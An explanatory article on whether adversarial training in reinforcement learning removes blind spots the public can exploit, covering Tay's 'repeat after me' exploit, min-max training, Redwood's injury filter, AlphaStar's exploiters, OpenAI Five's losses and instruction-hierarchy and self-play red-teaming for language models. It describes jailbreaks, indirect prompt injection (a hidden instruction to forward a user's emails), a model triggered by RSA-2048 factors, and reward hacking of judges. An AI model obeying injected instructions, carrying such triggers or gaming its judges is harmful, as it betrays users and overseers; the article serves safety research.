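# Does adversarial training during reinforcement learning prevent blind spots that the public can exploit?

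## What a systematic blind spot is and how training against attackers works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Developers use this method for game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. A system trained this way can do very well on average and still fail every time it meets one particular kind of input. Such a failing is called a systematic blind spot. Adversarial training is an attempt to remove these failings before release. While the system is still learning, its developers expose it to inputs chosen to make it fail and reward it for behaving well on them. How well this works matters most for systems open to the public, since a person who finds a blind spot can tell everyone else about it.

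Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is an early example of the public exploiting a single weakness. Microsoft had tested the bot for abuse and given it safe stock answers on some heated topics. According to O'Reilly's book chapter *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a 4chan post within hours of the launch linked to Tay's account and urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever words came next. Once people had worked this out, Walker (2016) wrote in *Reason* the following day, they were soon getting Tay to say the most offensive things they could come up with. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. In its apology, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in the bot.

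Tay was not a reinforcement learning agent. It learned from the language of the tweets people sent it, which created a further problem. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) describes how the bot began by repeating offensive remarks and soon produced them unprompted. A system that stops learning before release does not have that problem, but it can easily have a blind spot like the one that "repeat after me" exploited. Tay's makers had looked for abuse but missed this form of it, which took no skill and worked as well for the thousandth user as for the first.

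### Why average reward leaves rare failures in place

A system's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. It gives each possible action a probability that depends on the situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. At first its policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The thermostat earns more reward when it turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, so over many attempts training shifts the policy toward those actions.

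For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole reply. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, developers draw prompts from a fixed dataset, and a scoring model rates each reply. With x for the prompt, y for the reply, D for the dataset and r for the reward, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

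To compute the training objective, developers draw many prompts, let the model reply to each, score the replies, and average the scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, but that penalty is averaged over the same prompts.

Training to raise the average score gives little weight to rare failures. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up one in a million of the dataset, and the model scores 0 on it where it could score 1. Fixing the failure completely would raise the average by 0.000001. A small improvement in tone that adds 0.001 to every ordinary reply would raise it about a thousand times as much. The rare prompt may also never appear in training, since the chance that 300,000 random draws all miss it is about 74%. The model may still handle the rare prompt correctly by generalising from common ones, but if it doesn't, almost nothing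 in the training pushes it to change.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness, because it also draws inputs at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars that needs the chance of a crash to be below one in 100 million miles. The company must drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it has met that target. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, also trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 practice runs, or episodes. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 random episodes would show no falls about nine times in ten, and the developer would probably conclude that the agent was safe.

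Deliberate search found failures much faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the starting pose alone, whether the agent would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, so they used records of earlier, clumsier versions, assuming that these had failed in related ways. The search drew a batch of starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The typical humanoid agent fell after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. In a driving simulator, the search needed about 5 episodes to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. All the starting poses and tracks came from the same distribution as the ordinary tests, so the agents could have met these failures in normal use.

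### Random errors and systematic blind spots

The humanoid result also shows that two systems with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how easily someone can make them fail. If f(x) is the chance that a system fails on input x, its average failure rate is the mean of f(x) over ordinary inputs. That mean can be low because f(x) is low everywhere, as with random error, or because f(x) is zero nearly everywhere but close to 1 in a small region, called a systematic blind spot.

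Two hypothetical chatbots each fail on one ordinary prompt in a thousand. The first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any prompt. The second always fails on prompts that contain a certain phrase, which one prompt in a thousand does, and never fails otherwise. Someone who wants a hundred failures needs about 100,000 attempts with the first chatbot. With the second, they need about 1,000 attempts to stumble on the phrase and 99 more to reuse it. Anyone who then reads about the phrase online can cause a failure on the first attempt. The phrase only has to be discovered once, so it does not matter much to the public if finding it was hard. Uesato and colleagues show more generally that an attacker who knows each input's probability of causing a failure does best by repeating the input with the highest probability.

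The average failure rate also rises as news of the phrase spreads. If a tenth of users start to type it, the second chatbot fails in at least a tenth of its conversations, although the model has not changed. The failure rate measured before release was correct for a public that had not yet heard of the phrase.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) offers one explanation for why failures cluster in this way. It studies agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. In its example, a car learns in a simulator that contains no ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot represent the difference between a street with an ambulance and a street without one, so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. Formally, a simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state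 that looks the same to the agent. More practice in the same simulator cannot help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that such errors correlate with features the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle. They use this regularity to predict where the agent should ask a human for help, but an attacker could also exploit it.

Language models have blind spots of a somewhat different origin. The model can usually understand the input that causes the failure. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a group of attacks that work through "mismatched generalization", in which the input falls outside the model's safety training but within its general abilities. A request that the model would refuse in plain English may succeed in a rarely used language or in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The model has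 learned to understand the language or encoding but hasn't learned that its refusals should apply there too.

Real blind spots are seldom as reliable as the phrase in the example. A trick may work only one time in three, or only after some adjustment to the request, but a user who can try again still needs little effort to exploit it.

### The min-max objective

If the public will search for the inputs a model handles worst, it makes sense to train the model on those inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard statement of this idea, applied to image classifiers. Researchers already knew that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry and colleagues first specified which changes an attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by up to a small amount. They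 then trained the classifier to minimize its error under the worst of those changes.

For reinforcement learning the same objective reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{a \in A}\; J(\pi, a)$$

where A is the set of allowed attacks and J(π, a) is the average reward of policy π under attack a. In words: choose the policy that does best under the worst allowed attack. The inner part, the minimum, is the attacker's problem. The outer part is the defender's. The order matters, because the attack comes after the policy is fixed, and this is also the position of the public, which gets to study a finished product. (Mądry and colleagues measured error where reinforcement learning measures reward, so in their version the attacker maximises and the defender minimises. Hence the name "min-max".)

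Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. In practice developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Hold the current policy still and search for attacks that give it a low reward.
2. Add the successful attacks to the training material, next to the ordinary tasks.
3. Update the policy so that it earns more reward on both.
4. Search again, this time against the updated policy.

The attacker in step 1 may be a person, a search algorithm or another model that learns at the same time as the defender, which is called self-play. Mądry and colleagues used an algorithm that changes a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and they trained on the altered pictures instead of the originals. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time, and their best network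 for small colour photographs was right 46% of the time.

The humanoid experiments show why skipping step 4 would be a mistake. Uesato and colleagues also tried a less demanding test, which restarted each finished agent from every pose that had made it fall during training. The test found no failures in one of the five agents, although that agent could still fall from other poses. It had learned to handle the cases it had practised, but the underlying weakness remained.

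The min-max objective guarantees that if the policy does well under the worst attack in A, no attack in A can beat it. But the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside A, and it holds only if the search found the worst attack inside A. Mądry and colleagues point out that one can never be certain of that. Their evidence for images was encouraging: when they restarted their search from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the results were all about equally bad for the classifier. They did not rule out a rare and much worse attack.

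Both conditions are harder to meet with language models. The allowed attacks include almost anything a person can type or put on a web page, and there is no obvious equivalent of shifting each pixel slightly. Training therefore covers only the attacks tried during the search. A more varied set of attackers approximates the worst case better, which is how Mądry and colleagues interpret training against several attackers at once.

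### Terms for attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt from the user that gets a model to provide help it was supposed to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not trust. The injection is direct when the user types it, for example to override a company's instructions to its customer-service bot. It is indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. In that case, the user is the victim and the attacker never talks to the assistant.

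NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Both arrive as one long text, and the model has to infer which parts are commands.

Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, says an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue was wrong to classify it as one. The 2025 edition groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks". Separating jailbreaks from indirect injections is useful for judging a defence, because a model could become good at resisting one and remain poor at resisting the other. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules, while in an indirect injection an outsider works against the user.

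NIST calls an attack universal if it works on a model across many separate requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A jailbreak with both properties is about the worst case for a developer, because someone can find it on a freely downloadable model and then use it on a commercial one.

Attack success rate, the usual measure of a defence, is easy to misread because it can mean either the share of individual attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works. The second number may be much higher. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts in each scenario succeeds in about 65% of scenarios.

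The result also depends on who is attacking. A fixed list of old attacks shows whether the developer has dealt with known problems. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or trains an attack against the finished defence and can change approach when it fails. This test is harder and closer to the conditions of public release. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that defences were either already broken or had not yet attracted a serious effort to break them. Even a good adaptive test has a limited budget, and NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can find.

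### A small game

A made-up game shows how the choice of training attacks determines which defence a developer ends up with. The game has two attacks, A1 and A2, and three possible defences. The table gives the defender's score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is complete failure.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence D1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence D2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defence D3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

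If the developer trains on A1 alone, D1 scores 1 and D3 scores 0.9, so training selects D1. The developer sees perfect results until somebody tries A2, which works against D1 every time.

The developer now repeats the search, finds A2, and trains on that instead. D2 scores 1 and D3 again scores 0.9, so training moves to D2. But D2 has no protection against A1, so the next search finds A1 and training returns to D1. This cycle can repeat forever, with each round fixing the latest attack and passing over D3 because it scores 0.1 less.

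An even mixture of the two attacks ends the cycle. D1 and D2 now average 0.5 and D3 averages 0.9, so training picks D3, which is also the min-max answer. The mixture does not have to be exactly even, because D3 has the highest average whenever A1 makes up more than 10% and less than 90% of the attacks. Step 2 of the loop adds new attacks to the old ones because replacing them would bring the cycle back. D3 is, however, slightly worse against each attack than the defence that specialises in it.

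Suppose there is also a third attack, A3, that the training attacker never tries, and that all three defences score 0 against it. Training proceeds as before, so the developer still arrives at D3 and measures a worst case of 0.9, which is correct for the attacks in the search. But a member of the public who comes across A3 will beat the system every time, much as researchers beat Go programs that play better than any human.

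Training may even reject a safer defence that was available. Suppose D4 scores 0.8 against all three attacks. As long as the search finds only A1 and A2, D3 beats D4 by 0.9 to 0.8. Finding A3 once is not enough to change this if the developer trains on average reward over the mixture of attacks. D4 overtakes D3 only when A3 makes up more than a ninth of the training attacks, with A1 and A2 sharing the rest equally. Below that share, training still chooses D3, which A3 always defeats, even though the developer has already seen A3 work.

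## The case for attacks during training, from robot control to StarCraft

In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a powerful AI system needs more than good average performance, because it could quickly do irreversible damage. It must never fail too badly, even on inputs that are rare or unlike anything in its training. To find catastrophic failures, he proposed training an adversary to search for inputs that cause them, then training the system on whatever the adversary finds. If a capable adversary finds no such inputs, the developer can hope that none exist.

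Christiano wants to rule out "malign" failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively harmful, but he tolerates benign ones, such as an honest misunderstanding. He assumes that an overseer, perhaps one much more capable than the system, can recognise a malign failure from the input and output, so the adversary only has to find an input that causes one.

### Failures that the search misses

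Christiano raised the main objection to this proposal himself. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will expose failures that the developer's adversary missed. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 20th then takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. Each doubling of the search time yields only one more failure, so a public that searches a thousand times as long as the developer will find about ten more. The doubling is only an illustration, but any similar rise in search time leaves some failures for the public to find.

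Christiano's remedy is to make the adversary's job easier. Developers have advantages outsiders usually lack, such as being able to look inside the model while it trains. If they can see how it might fail, they can construct examples of that failure and train on them. He warned, though, that many rounds of this might remove only the failures people can understand. In his view, a developer with any doubts about the method should treat even one potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

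Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every failure. But he doubted that anyone could tell when it had, calling it "very hard to knowably meet this standard", and a single overlooked failure could lead to catastrophe. Even if he is right, adversarial training could still make systems safer. His doubt matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release a system and the only evidence that it is safe is a search that found no failures.

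Some inputs are too hard for any practical search to find. Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce the input.

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Evan Hubinger developed at OpenAI with his guidance, asks the adversary only to describe such inputs, for example as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on them. In Hubinger's version the model receives a penalty of

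$$L = P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

where α is the description, the first factor is the chance that an input after release fits it, and the second is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. If the description fits one input in 10,000 and the model would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is 0.00005. Nobody can run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so the overseer has to work out the answer from the model's internal workings. Hubinger therefore concludes that the method depends on progress in understanding those workings. The early experiments all used the ordinary method, with attacks that a person or a program actually carried out.

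### Robots that learn while something pushes them

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an opponent that tried to knock them off balance. They wanted policies that would still work when the real world differed from the simulator. They treated any such difference as an extra force. For instance, higher friction than expected acts like a push against the direction of movement wherever the robot touches the ground.

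A second network, the adversary, learned to apply forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and feet of a two-legged runner. Its reward was the negative of the robot's. The robot trained for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trained against a fixed robot, and so on. The researchers had to limit the adversary's strength, because a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task, and the robot then learns nothing useful.

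The adversaries found some effective attacks. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole balanced. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could simply have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary for each of five tasks and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. They then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, which makes this an adaptive attack. The adversarially trained policies performed better under this attack. They also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's weight or the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant in training. Without disturbances, adversarial training lowered scores little or not at all.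 The best policy for the two-legged runner scored 5,444 with it and 5,093 without, while the best hopper scored 3,590 with it and 3,614 without.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), however, found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against a single adversary did not consistently make robots more robust, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policies. They explain this with the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may fall over when the wind stops. Training on attack A1 alone caused the same problem in the small game above.

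To solve this, they trained the robot against a population of adversaries, each with different random starting values, and drew one at random for each practice run. Once the robot can handle wind from the north, for example, another adversary gains by blowing from the south. Robots trained this way withstood new adversaries, and their robustness improved on every task the researchers tried. The study shows that success against one training opponent can be misleading. It does not show that Pinto and colleagues were wrong about their robots, because it used a different learning algorithm from theirs and its adversaries altered the robot's own movements instead of pushing on its body.

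Uesato and colleagues helped the adversary find failures by training a failure predictor on versions of the same agent that failed more often. The predictor took 70 minutes to train, and on the humanoid task it cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to 6 minutes.

That study was mainly about testing, but it contains some evidence about training. The researchers trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which is a hand-made form of adversarial training. Its failure rate fell about 20-fold. Few of the tracks it crashed on during training could also occur in the test, and the finished agent drove all of those safely when the researchers replayed them. But it still typically crashed on about one random track in 1,000.

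They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Testing that concentrated on risky poses identified a version more than three times as reliable. The latest version was not necessarily the best, because falls were too rare for ordinary training to reduce them steadily.

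The humanoid experiment is also relevant to Shah's doubt. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes to measure how often the agent fell. Their method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate that rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. The estimate would have been far less stable if the search had largely overlooked some kind of fall, so the researchers could check how complete the search was. They could do this only because they knew the distribution of starting poses and could run such a large random test. Nobody has a comparable distribution for what members of the public will try.

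### People with tools against a text filter

Christiano also proposed the project that became the first serious test of his idea on language. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which was done at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the filter, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The filter learned from examples labelled by people rather than through reinforcement learning, but the loop of attacking and retraining was the same.

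The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, looking for injuries that the filter would miss. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors produced another 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Every version of the filter trained on 166,210 examples, so any improvement came from the kind of examples, not their number.

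| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

A random test of about 100,000 ordinary story continuations showed no difference between the filters before and after adversarial training. The improvement appeared only when people tried to fool the filter. Both versions were very cautious and blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

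Later filters caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones, so training did not seem to cycle as it does in the small game when each new attack replaces the last. Attacks that beat the final filter also worked nearly as well on earlier filters, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses were left over from those filters and were not side effects of the training.

The remaining failures seemed less serious too. In the worst one sampled from the first filter, a character turned out to have lost a hand, while the worst from the final filter only implied that someone's father had died. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per filter. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with tactics the contractors hadn't used, they could still get direct descriptions of injury past the filters.

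According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the project originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as its makers could tell. A filter that a contractor can beat in 26 minutes falls far short of that aim, and Redwood later said its first announcement had been too positive. On Christiano's illustrative curve, removing a single failure would double the search time. Ziegler and colleagues' model was small and probably misunderstood many of the stories, so they expected a larger one to do substantially better, but not to change the basic situation. They measured how long it took to find each new failure but not whether other people could reuse it, so the study does not show how many of these failures were blind spots that could spread.

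### How AlphaStar's league works

Human attackers are slow, and Ziegler and colleagues tried without success to train a language model to do the attacking instead. Attackers are much easier to train in a game, because the result shows automatically whether an attack worked. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced a program that used such attackers at a very large scale. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races, each with different units.

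Strategies in StarCraft often beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that practises only against its latest self can therefore keep changing strategy without getting better. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by training a whole league of agents:

1. Each agent began by imitating human players, using 971,000 recorded games.
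2. Twelve agents then learned by reinforcement: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The main agents were the ones the researchers wanted to use in the end.
3. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.
4. Each agent kept playing opponents drawn from the league and learned from the results. After 44 days the league had created almost 900 players.

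**Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against them plays older versions half the time, so it wins often enough to learn. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system adds a copy to the league and resets the exploiter to its original imitation of human play. The exploiter then has to find a way to win again, which encourages variety.

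**League exploiters** play against all past players and look for what Vinyals and colleagues call "global blind spots", meaning strategies that no player in the league can beat. The system saves a copy of the exploiter when it beats every player in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then has a 25% chance of resetting it. Both types of exploiter can be useful even if they lose to most opponents, as long as they reveal a weakness in the main agents.

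**Main agents** play 35% of their games against current main agents. In another 50% they face past players from the whole league, and the system favours the ones they find hardest. If w is the agent's chance of beating a particular opponent, the probability of drawing that opponent is proportional to

$$f(w) = (1 - w)^p$$

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the system concentrates on difficult opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats is never drawn.

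Suppose the league has 100 past players, and the agent beats 99 of them 90% of the time but always loses to the last. If every opponent were equally likely, the agent would meet the last one in only 1% of these games and would lose little by ignoring it. With p equal to 2, the 99 easier opponents have a combined weight of 0.99 and the last one has a weight of 1, so the agent meets it in about half of these games. In the small game above, training on the average kept producing a defence that A3 always defeated, because A3 was too rare. Under this rule, an attack appears more often in training for as long as it works.

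Once the agent learns to beat an opponent, it meets that opponent less often and might forget how to win. To reduce this risk, the agent plays the remaining 15% of its games against past main exploiters and old versions of the main agents that it can no longer beat.

In a demonstration game, AlphaStar left a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings and blocked it with a single unit. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* reports that Vinyals attributed this tactic to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters.

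### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's design by training smaller versions with and without exploiters, using one map, one race and a shorter training run. Elo rates playing strength, measured here against a set of test agents. Relative population performance measures how hard the whole league is to exploit, and higher is better.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
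|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the usual formula, a rise of 284 Elo points means the stronger player would win about 84% of games against the weaker one. The change in exploitability is more striking, because the league without exploiters scored only 6% even though its main agents were competent. The exploitability measure covers only the opponents the researchers had, since nobody can compute the best possible StarCraft opponent.

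A related experiment, using main agents only, compared pure self-play with the mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. The ratings were almost the same, at 1,519 and 1,540, even though the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. Its win rate against its toughest past opponent averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

This protection took a lot of hardware, because nine of the twelve learning agents existed only to attack and each had as much hardware as a main agent. The resets were also a fairly indirect way of getting varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) used a more direct method to look for weaknesses in a finished football-playing agent. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and kept the most damaging situations it found in each, so that one weakness in one part of the pitch could not fill its records.

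The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played only 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five against the public

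OpenAI ran a test much closer to public release with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Five by self-play without dedicated exploiters. Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, with random variation in the characters and equipment. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champion team, OG, two games to nil.

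OpenAI already knew that strong play did not rule out blind spots. It had earlier let players at a tournament try to beat a simpler one-against-one bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts their successful tricks into three types. In one, the player kept luring the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase as soon as they appeared, until dozens were following. When OpenAI announced that anyone could play Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, it said it did not know how far Five could be exploited in the same way.

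Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues count 3,140 abandoned games as wins, mostly games that the humans were losing or expected to lose. Excluding these games raises Five's loss rate to only about 1%.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. These numbers don't quite fit the official totals, because if 29 teams shared 42 wins and one of them had ten, at most two others could have had three. The ten wins came in a row, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, and the team consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map at once instead of meeting the other team in a fight.

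Luck is a poor explanation for that streak. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, and a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. The team may have been exceptionally good, but its reliance on one strategy suggests that it had found a systematic blind spot. Most teams never won, and exploiting this weakness took far more skill than typing "repeat after me" to Tay. The event also lasted only four days, so other teams had little time to learn the method.

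Neither program shows how well exploiters protect a system from the public. AlphaStar trained with exploiters, but the people it played did not know they were facing it. Five played people who were trying to beat it, but it had trained without exploiters. The two games are also too different to compare their results directly. The best evidence for exploiters is the AlphaStar experiment that added them one type at a time, in which the opponents were other programs. The people who later attacked Go programs trained by self-play had much longer to search for a weakness than Five's opponents did.

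## Training a language model against an attacker that learns

AlphaStar's exploiters could learn from who won each game, but a chatbot conversation has no comparable outcome that shows whether a reply was harmful. Developers who train a language model against an attacker therefore need a way to score each exchange, and both models may learn to exploit scoring mistakes. Recent methods differ in how they score exchanges and in how much the attacker adapts to the defender.

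### Prepared conflicts checked by a script

The least adaptive method has no attacker. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a short program for each instruction to produce the reply that obeys it. The model then learns to prefer the reply that obeys the instruction with more authority. All the examples exist before training starts, so they do not change as the model improves.

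Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also prepare their tasks in advance, but a second model writes the attacks during training. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to teach an instruction hierarchy, which is a rule for deciding between conflicting instructions. System messages from the company that provides the model rank highest. Below them come the developer of the app, then the user, and finally text from tools such as web search. Let C_i be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, and B_i the set of replies still allowed after that rank. Then

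$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids the model from revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can keep the PIN secret and write in French, so it should do both. The same rule covers jailbreaks if the system message contains a safety policy. It also covers indirect prompt injections, because text from tools has the lowest rank.

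Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only valid JSON (a data format), and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. It also has a Python script that checks the reply. The defender's reward is in essence

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if reply } y \text{ passes the script} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

OpenAI's 2024 version of this training had only three ranks and used language models as judges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. Guo and colleagues switched to scripts because people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply breaks a rule, and a model in training may find replies that a judge wrongly approves, which is called reward hacking. A script that searches the reply for a PIN returns the same result every time. The script also stays valid whatever the attacker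 writes, because the attacker controls only the low-ranked message and the correct outcome depends only on the high-ranked instruction. But the researchers had to leave out any task that a script cannot judge, including jailbreaks.

The training tasks also block two ways of earning reward without learning the hierarchy. They are easy, because the attacker could otherwise win by making them harder, for example by turning a simple count into a count of thousands of words. Some tasks only look like attacks, and the defender fails these if it refuses. One example is a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

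The attacker is a language model without safety guardrails. It proposes a message, tries it on the current defender, sees whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. Its final message becomes a training example. The attacks get harder as the defender improves, but the attacker's weights never change, so it does not get better at attacking from one task to the next.

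Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It resisted 44% of a fixed internal set of prompt injections before this training and 100% after. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test that also covers prompt injection, its score rose only from 88% to 91%.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models on these tasks, offering bounties for success and letting them refine each attack. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52, compared with 33). If people share the attacks they discover, it matters more whether anyone succeeds than how often each person does. About 17 people worked on most combinations of model and task type. If each had an independent 11.7% chance,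 at least one of the 17 would succeed about 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes are likely to cluster in the easier task types.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues froze the trained defender and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which earned reward whenever the script marked the defender's reply as a failure. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training, so the defender still had weaknesses that a learning attacker could find. They suggest training both models at once, but suspect this will need script-checked rewards at large scale, because the two models' goals could otherwise drift away from real robustness. The next three methods all train attacker and defender together and rely on models as judges.

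### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Each round starts with a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. As the attacker, the model rewrites the seed to make a harmful request harder to recognise or a benign one look suspicious. It then replies to the rewritten prompt as the defender. A judge model labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

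The main part of the defender's reward has two terms. It gains r_harm for a harmless reply and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses r_refusal for the reverse. The usual outcomes are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | r_harm + r_refusal |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | r_harm − r_refusal |
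| Harmful | Harmful help | −r_harm − r_refusal |
| Benign | Helpful answer | r_harm + r_refusal |
| Benign | Refusal | r_harm − r_refusal |

The attacker's reward from the game is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. Some seeds must be benign because a defender trained only on harmful prompts could win by refusing everything. Separately from the zero-sum reward, both roles receive a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker receives another for keeping harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign.

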